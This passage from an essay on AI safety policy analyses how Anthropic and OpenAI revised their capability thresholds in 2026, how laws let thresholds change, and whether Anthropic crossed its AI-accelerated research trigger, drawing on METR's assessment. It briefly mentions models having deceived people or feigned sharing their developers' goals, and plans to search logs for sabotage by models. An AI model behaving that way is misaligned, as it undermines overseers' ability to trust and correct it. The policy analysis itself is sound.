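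Anthropic published four more versions by 8 July. Some changes strengthened outside oversight, such as one in April that gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on its policy, the power to request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Other changes weakened oversight. Version 3.4 guarantees the completely unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees, whereas earlier versions guaranteed them to all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic wanted to contain sensitive information as it grew, but the change also reduces the number of people who could notice that something is missing.

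### Who can change a threshold in law

Legislators can let officials update a threshold without a new law. The EU's AI Act directs the European Commission to raise or lower its compute threshold when necessary to keep up with technology, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, each have three months to object to a change and can extend this by another three. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk.

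California's SB 53 has a slower process. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend updates, but only the legislature can change the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the department recommended a change in January 2027 and legislators passed it that year, it would normally take effect in January 2028. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, the threshold would become three times too high during the year it took to correct it.

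The slower process prevents a company from winning a looser threshold by persuading a few officials, because elected legislators have to vote for the change. The EU's process works better for a number that everyone expects to go out of date, and California's works better for deciding which dangers the law should cover. A legislature could combine them by letting officials tighten a threshold quickly but requiring a vote to loosen it.

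Under SB 53, large developers must review their own frameworks at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. They don't need anyone's approval to make the change. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the law as a way to generate evidence for future policy, and a public record of changes is useful for that. But the record does not prevent a company from dropping a threshold shortly before a model would have crossed it.

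### A procedure for revising a metric

The cases suggest a procedure with five steps.

1. **Say in advance what evidence would change the metric.** The evidence should include reasons to tighten as well as reasons to loosen. A developer might write that it will stop relying on a biology test if outside testers raise a model's score by more than ten points through better elicitation. It might also write that it will consider a higher threshold if two independent trials, each with at least 350 novices per group, find that models give no meaningful help.
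2. **Run the old and new metrics side by side.** If they disagree about a model, the developer should find out why before it retires the old one.
3. **Keep the stricter result in force meanwhile.** If either metric calls for a safeguard, the safeguard applies. This needs an end date, or the developer will accumulate old metrics forever.
4. **Require outside approval to loosen.** The developer can tighten a metric on its own. To loosen one, it needs the agreement of someone who doesn't profit from the decision.
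5. **Publish the change.** The developer should publish the old text, the new text and the reasons, and show how its recent models would have fared under both.

Developers may disagree with outsiders about what counts as loosening a trigger, especially when the new metric measures something different from the old one. A practical test is to apply both metrics to the developer's past models. If any of those models would have needed safeguards under the old metric but not under the new one, the change needs approval.

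Past models are also useful because new ones arrive too slowly for developers to compare two metrics properly on those alone. Even if the metrics agree about four new models in a row, they could still disagree about as many as half of all models, since at that rate they would agree four times in a row about 6% of the time. If they agree about ten in a row, the highest plausible rate of disagreement falls to about a quarter. A developer that has kept its older models can run both metrics on them, although agreement about weak models reveals little about how the metrics will behave near the threshold.

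The procedure has drawbacks. Running two metrics at once causes more false alarms than running one. An outside approver may also be too cautious, because people will blame it for a disaster but not for a useful product that arrived late. If approval takes a year, developers will write vague metrics that never need revising. The approver should therefore have a deadline, perhaps 60 days, and have to publish its reasons for refusing.

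Outside approval is the most important of the five steps because it addresses the selective drift in the yearly review example. A developer can complete the other four and still adopt only the revisions it likes.

### How the AI revisions compare

The table applies the procedure to the two companies' revisions of 2026.

| Step | OpenAI, from August | Anthropic, February |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence stated in advance | No: two unexpected events prompted the rewrite | Partly: the old policy said when it might lower safeguards, but Anthropic did not invoke that clause |
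| Old and new side by side | Partly: it applied the old threshold to Astra during the rewrite | Partly: risk reports compare its practice with the stricter industry recommendations |
| Stricter rule in force meanwhile | Yes: it added safeguards at once | Partly: it kept existing protections but dropped future requirements at once |
| Outside approval to loosen | No: it plans to involve outside organisations but has not announced a veto | No: the board approves changes after consulting the trust |
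| Publication | Partly: it announced the rewrite and its reasons early | Yes: it published its reasons and a log of changes |

Anthropic does better at stating evidence in advance and at publishing its changes. OpenAI does better only at keeping the stricter rule in force, and its test there has been easier because in August it was adding safeguards, which a company should be free to do alone. It will face a harder test if the finished framework allows something the old one would have stopped.

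Anthropic's main failure is at the fourth step. The old escape clause depended on a rival going ahead without equivalent safeguards, and the company did not claim this had happened. It writes that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses and careless rivals take over, "has not yet arisen". An outside approver could reasonably have told Anthropic to keep the promise until that situation arose.

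GovAI considered an escape clause but noted that a company relying on one has an incentive to argue that its own models add little to the risk from everyone else's. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy keeps this incentive, since Anthropic can still use that argument to justify going ahead, though the board and the trust must approve. Anthropic could also let the trust veto any change that loosens the policy itself.

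A smaller revision shows why timing matters. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with standing access to the systems that handle model weights. It put the standard into effect that month. The company said that the danger came mainly from large numbers of users bypassing a model's refusals, and that few employees were in a position to steal a model. This argument is plausible, but a company that revises a standard just before having to meet it can't easily show that it would have made the same change a year earlier. Under the procedure, the broader standard would have stayed in force until an outsider agreed to the change, which might have delayed the launch.

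Anthropic's threshold for AI research raises a similar question. On 10 February 2026, the company reported that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the lower of the threshold's two levels. Two weeks later, version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed that level.

Anthropic has a good record of publishing changes, with one gap. It offers marked-up comparisons for most of its minor revisions but lists none for version 3.0, the most important revision. Because that version was a complete rewrite, a line-by-line comparison would be hard to read, and a table of old and new commitments would have been more useful.

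### Whether if-then commitments have failed

Some people who work on AI safety concluded from Anthropic's rewrite that if-then commitments have failed. In their view, nobody ever developed tests clear enough to serve as the "if", and Anthropic, which had gone furthest, has now withdrawn the "then". They also think talented people spent years on capability tests and company policies when they could have been persuading governments to slow AI directly, through measures that don't depend on a test for dangerous capabilities, such as making developers liable for harm, taxing chips or halting new data centres.

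Defenders reply that governments also showed little interest in slowing AI directly, so the failure of their approach doesn't show that a direct slowdown would have worked. They add that a general pause in 2023 would have come too early to prevent much danger and would have deprived researchers of several years of studying increasingly capable models. Capability tests are also useful without any commitment attached, because governments and the public can learn from them what models can do.

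The companies' behaviour only partly supports the critics. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to build better filters against weapons requests, and it kept the ASL-3 protections after the rewrite. OpenAI's threshold also had an effect. The company might have tightened security after the Hugging Face breach anyway, but it extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools specifically because Astra might have reached the Critical level. If-then commitments seem to work when the safeguard is demanding but achievable, but the promise to stop for as long as necessary, even while competitors continued, failed.

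Other critics propose *retroactive if-then commitments*, under which developers would ask what conditions a sensible person would have set several years ago and honour them, even though nobody wrote them down at the time. Someone writing in 2020 might have called for a pause if an AI system deceived people or pretended to share its developers' goals. Models have since done both, or come close, so supporters think developers should pause until safety researchers agree on what safeguards are needed. In their view, a developer should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous, even if the evidence is ambiguous.

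The argument is useful for noticing when standards slip. People can get used to behaviour that would once have alarmed them, and a threshold that moves a little with each model may never take effect. But it is easy to choose the conditions with hindsight. Suppose someone in 2020 could have written 20 plausible conditions, each with a 20% chance of being met by now even if AI were developing safely. The chance that at least one would have been met is about 99%. Some early conditions were also wrong. Biologists in 1976 thought primate DNA needed especially strict containment, and they were right to change their minds once they had evidence.

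A fairer version would use only conditions that companies published. In 2023, Anthropic treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stronger safeguards. In 2024, it changed this to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, because it no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered justified the ASL-3 standard. Outside evaluators could test today's models against retired conditions such as this one. If a model met one, the company would have to show either that the original fear was mistaken or that its current safeguards deal with it. Otherwise, it would restore the safeguard it had originally promised.

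## A worked case: Anthropic's trigger for AI-accelerated research

In November 2026, well-informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for AI-accelerated research. They fear that AI will speed up its own development so much that dangerous abilities arrive before anyone has prepared. Anthropic uses the pace of progress as its early indicator, so we can ask the same questions about this current trigger as about the older cases.

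### What has to double

Anthropic's July 2026 policy gives two ways to meet the threshold. Either Anthropic's models become able to replace its whole research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress accelerates dramatically. The dispute is about the acceleration, which the policy defines as "double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities.

The trigger requires Anthropic to observe or expect a rate of progress double what it would otherwise have expected. The rate must also be double the fastest pace the company sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to research. Automation must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

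In the policy's example, training compute and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain. If compute still only triples, efficiency has to improve 27-fold, which is three years of the usual improvement (3 × 3 × 3). AI would therefore have to triple the pace of software research to double the overall pace of progress.

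In July, Anthropic also decided that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be far slower without AI. Suppose automation doubled the pace of progress while a chip shortage halved it. Progress would look normal and the trigger would not take effect, although AI was doing much of the research. This rule makes sense if the danger is runaway acceleration, but it doesn't address the danger that people lose track of how their models are made. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

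Crossing the threshold has modest automatic consequences. Anthropic would class the model as "highly capable". If the company then cut so much from a public risk report that outsiders couldn't judge the risk, it would have to show a nearly complete version to at least one outside reviewer with no financial interest in Anthropic and ask for public comments within 30 days. The company's two conditional promises to delay would also take effect, but neither covers a close race against careless rivals.

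The policy also ties some plans to the threshold. Anthropic intends to log all critical development work, search the logs for sabotage by people or models, and fund ambitious security research. It recommends that all companies in the industry guard against their own insiders, including their chief executives, but does not promise to do this alone.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to Claude, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

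*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the evaluators saw test scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor got access to the models. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, but METR alone decided on the methods and conclusions.

For its main measurement, METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch capability index. It compared how fast scores had risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose between March 2024 and October 2025.

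| Analysis | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, including evidence it could not publish | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models and assumptions. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative choices fitted the data about equally well. METR has two explanations for the low figure in the third row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

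*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the scores for unreleased models make it hard to argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that the pace then returned to normal. One could argue this from the public models alone.

METR's figure may also overstate the case for a crossing, because its baseline is the average pace over a period, whereas the policy specifies the fastest sustained pace. Suppose scores rose by 10 points a year on average but by 12 during the fastest three generations. A current pace of 19 points a year would be 1.9 times the average but only about 1.6 times the fastest pace.

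METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times its earlier level. The policy requires only a plausible and substantial contribution from AI, so this condition is easy to meet.

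The condition is still worth having, because capabilities have accelerated before without AI doing the research. For example, the acceleration that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 came with reasoning models. Anthropic's best model at the time could handle software tasks that take a person about four minutes.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove details that could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, who is responsible for applying Anthropic's policy, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to verify but defended them on commercial grounds. Readers can see roughly where the 1.9 comes from, but they have to take the 80% on trust. METR's own team was not unanimous even about the doubling.

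### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reports that the company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were saturating. According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report was more equivocal. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under a factor of two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

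METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

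Cotra also argues that a doubling means researchers are working much more than twice as fast. On her assumptions, software research has to go two to three times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. Good ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones. She therefore guesses, with wide uncertainty, that the speed-up needed by now is about tenfold.

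People who doubt such figures point to the parts of research that AI has not sped up. A researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. Suppose an idea took two days to implement and five days to run. If AI cut the implementation time to almost nothing, each experiment would take about five days instead of seven, which is only about 1.4 times as fast. The company could run more experiments at the same time only if it had enough chips.

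Testing may also limit the pace of research. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it, and reports that Claude still lags well behind people in choosing goals. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, so more open-ended work could progress more slowly.

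METR looked for bottlenecks and found no obvious one that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This finding is the most important evidence against the sceptics, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. One sceptic, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, forecast too low a speed-up for this year (1.15 to 1.3 times), but a single low forecast is weak evidence against the sceptics' view.

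### What code output shows

Other indicators might answer the question, and the simplest is the share of code that AI writes. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025.

The share of code written by AI is a poor measure of research speed. If researchers spent half their time coding and AI did all of it instantly, they would work twice as fast, but research as a whole would speed up by less. An engineer who lets AI write every line of a minor tool also raises the share without advancing research. Redwood Research discusses a guess that engineers become less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90% of their code, because so much of the extra code has little value. A share already above 80% also has little room to rise, however fast research goes.

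Code per engineer has no such ceiling. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, worked out what eight times the code might mean. If researchers used to spend a share β of their time coding and now produce M times as much code, a standard economic model puts their overall speed-up at

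U = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is about 2.8, and this hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers will have moved their time away from coding, so AI must have made coding some 23 times faster to produce eight times the code. If it substitutes very well, they will have moved nearly all their time to coding, so a fourfold speedup is enough.

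Researchers also need computing power, so research speeds up less than the researchers do. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt in which, if researchers work U times as fast and computing power stays fixed, the pace of research is multiplied by U^0.55. Doubling the pace of research then requires researchers to work about 3.5 times as fast, well below Cotra's tenfold. The table applies the same formula to the available figures.

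| Evidence | Researcher speed-up | Implied speed-up of research |
|---|---|---|
| Eight times the code per engineer | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| The same, if AI uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same job | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Anthropic's staff poll, March 2026 | 4 | 2.1 |
| Informal staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 3.9 |

The 1.83 figure comes from a noisy sample of only ten developers, and the true number could easily be 1.2 or 2.6. The conversion also assumes that people choose how to spend their time rationally, but Kwa suspects that some write more code because doing it with AI is fun. Code per engineer therefore doesn't settle the question either, since it is consistent with research going anywhere from about one and a half times to nearly twice as fast.

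### Asking the staff

In the March poll, 130 members of Anthropic's research teams estimated how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with using no AI. The median answer was four times as much. In October, staff voted with emoji in Slack and estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as fast, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

These answers conflict with other evidence. By Greenblatt's formula, the March answer implies that research was already going more than twice as fast, yet in April Anthropic described the acceleration from the same model as "well short of" a doubling. The October answer implies a speed-up of nearly four times, which is above METR's range. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considered a true fourfold speed-up very unlikely. It would mean that AI was worth as much to Anthropic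 as having every technical employee fit four hours of work, including meetings, into each hour.

A well-known trial gives reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed. In early 2025, METR randomly decided whether open-source developers could use AI on each of their tasks. The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

That result doesn't show that AI slows anyone down now. The models were much weaker then, and Kwa attributes part of the gap to the developers' inexperience with AI, which doesn't apply to Anthropic's staff. But the result still shows that people can be wrong even about whether a tool helps or harms.

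According to Kwa, METR could not feasibly repeat the randomised trial with newer models because developers had come to prefer working with AI so strongly. In a survey, they estimated that AI made them about twice as fast. Even if some had agreed to work without AI, those who stood to gain most from it would have been the most likely to refuse, so the trial would have understated the benefit. Anthropic could avoid this problem by randomly giving some teams its newest internal model two weeks later than others. Nobody would have to work without AI, and the company would learn what each new model adds.

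Better surveys would help in the meantime. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence of low risk, and found it nearly worthless because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

### The share of research that Claude leads

In September, Anthropic began publishing an estimate of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The estimate rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

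This indicator is the closest to automation itself, and it may rise before the pace of progress does. But it has only months of data, and Anthropic's own models supply the ratings. It also depends on what counts as a piece of research. Suppose people lead 74 projects and Claude leads 26. If Claude then starts 50 small projects that nobody would otherwise have thought worth doing, its share rises to 51%, although people still lead the same 74. A better version would weight each project by the computing power it uses, or by whether its results end up in the next model. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators check the figure.

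The table puts the earlier questions to each indicator.

| Indicator | Does it stand for the outcome? | Record | Who reports it? | Can the developer game it? | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace of the capability index | Fairly well, for tasks with clear answers | One year of faster growth, with results that depend on the method | Anthropic supplies scores, METR analyses them | Yes, through the choice of tests and baseline | Little: it takes months to measure |
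| Share of code by AI | Poorly | Long, but close to its ceiling | Anthropic | Easily | None left |
| Code per engineer | Loosely | Grew far more than research speed | Anthropic | Easily, if it ever carries a penalty | Some |
| Staff estimates | Loosely | Poor: wrong direction in the 2025 trial | Anthropic's staff | Yes, through the wording | Good: a poll takes days |
| Share of research Claude leads | Well for automation, unproven for pace | A few months | Anthropic's models | Yes, through what counts as research | Probably the best |

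I would make the pace of the index the trigger and the share that Claude leads the early warning.

### When the range includes the threshold

We can't tell from this evidence whether the true figure is above or below two, and more data of the same kind won't help soon. To distinguish 1.9 from 2.0, METR would need an interval of about 0.1 on either side. Its present interval is more than six times as wide. Because random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, METR would need around forty times as many models. Even then, the choice of method could change the estimate by more than the remaining error.

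A trigger therefore needs a rule for cases where nobody can tell whether it has been met. The error-cost rule is a starting point. Treating METR's main interval as a lopsided bell curve around 1.9 gives roughly a 40% chance that the true figure exceeds two. At that probability, the company should act unless a false alarm would do more than two-thirds as much harm as a miss.

Anthropic has reasonable grounds for waiting to declare the threshold crossed. Every published measurement has a central estimate below two, and the one that includes all developers is far below. The policy's baseline is stricter than METR's. The evidence provides little information about open-ended research, where progress may be slower. If Anthropic made the declaration and then retracted it, people might pay less attention to the next one.

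The case for treating the threshold as met is stronger, mainly because METR's figure is an average over a year and so lags behind the current pace. If the pace had risen steadily from 1.4 times to 2.4 times during that year, the average would be 1.9, but the current pace would be well above the threshold of two. A sudden doubling would take a year to show up fully in the average, and by then the company would have made two years' progress. The policy allows for this lag by counting a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. Anthropic is close to expecting one, since it has warned investors that a crossing is imminent.

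A false alarm would also impose little burden. Anthropic would mostly have to let an outsider read its risk report, and METR has in effect already read the section on automated research. If the policy required a six-month pause, the same 40% would need much more discussion, though it would still be far too high to ignore.

This suggests matching each response to its cost. A sensible version would have three parts:

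- Cheap, reversible measures, such as logging and outside review, start when the top of the range reaches the threshold.
- Costly measures, such as delaying a model, start when the chance of a crossing exceeds the level that the error costs imply. The developer names the estimate it will use beforehand, so that nobody can choose between 1.4 and 1.97 afterwards.
- Either kind ends only when the whole range has stayed below the threshold for two assessments in a row.

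The last part prevents safeguards from switching on and off repeatedly. If the true pace were exactly two and Anthropic measured it every quarter, about half the readings would be above the threshold by chance alone.

Under these rules, Anthropic would have started logging and outside review by November at the latest, and arguably in August, when it wrote in a private report that a figure above two was plausible. Whether it should also delay a model would depend on downsides that the policy doesn't specify.

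Someone other than Anthropic should decide whether the threshold has been crossed, because the company has conflicting incentives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets its prospectus as a message to investors that the core business plan is to have AI improve itself, and that the company will lose to rivals if this fails. Appearing to progress quickly may therefore raise the share price, but declaring the threshold crossed invites scrutiny. The wording "may imminently meet" suggests fast progress without making that declaration.

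Outsiders can't see the evidence. Mowshowitz endorses a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena it, which would let people with no stake in the company examine it, though at some risk of leaks. As a smaller step, METR could publish its estimate of the probability that the threshold has been met, after reading all the evidence. This would give the public the one number needed for the decision, and rivals would learn almost nothing from it about how to build a better model.
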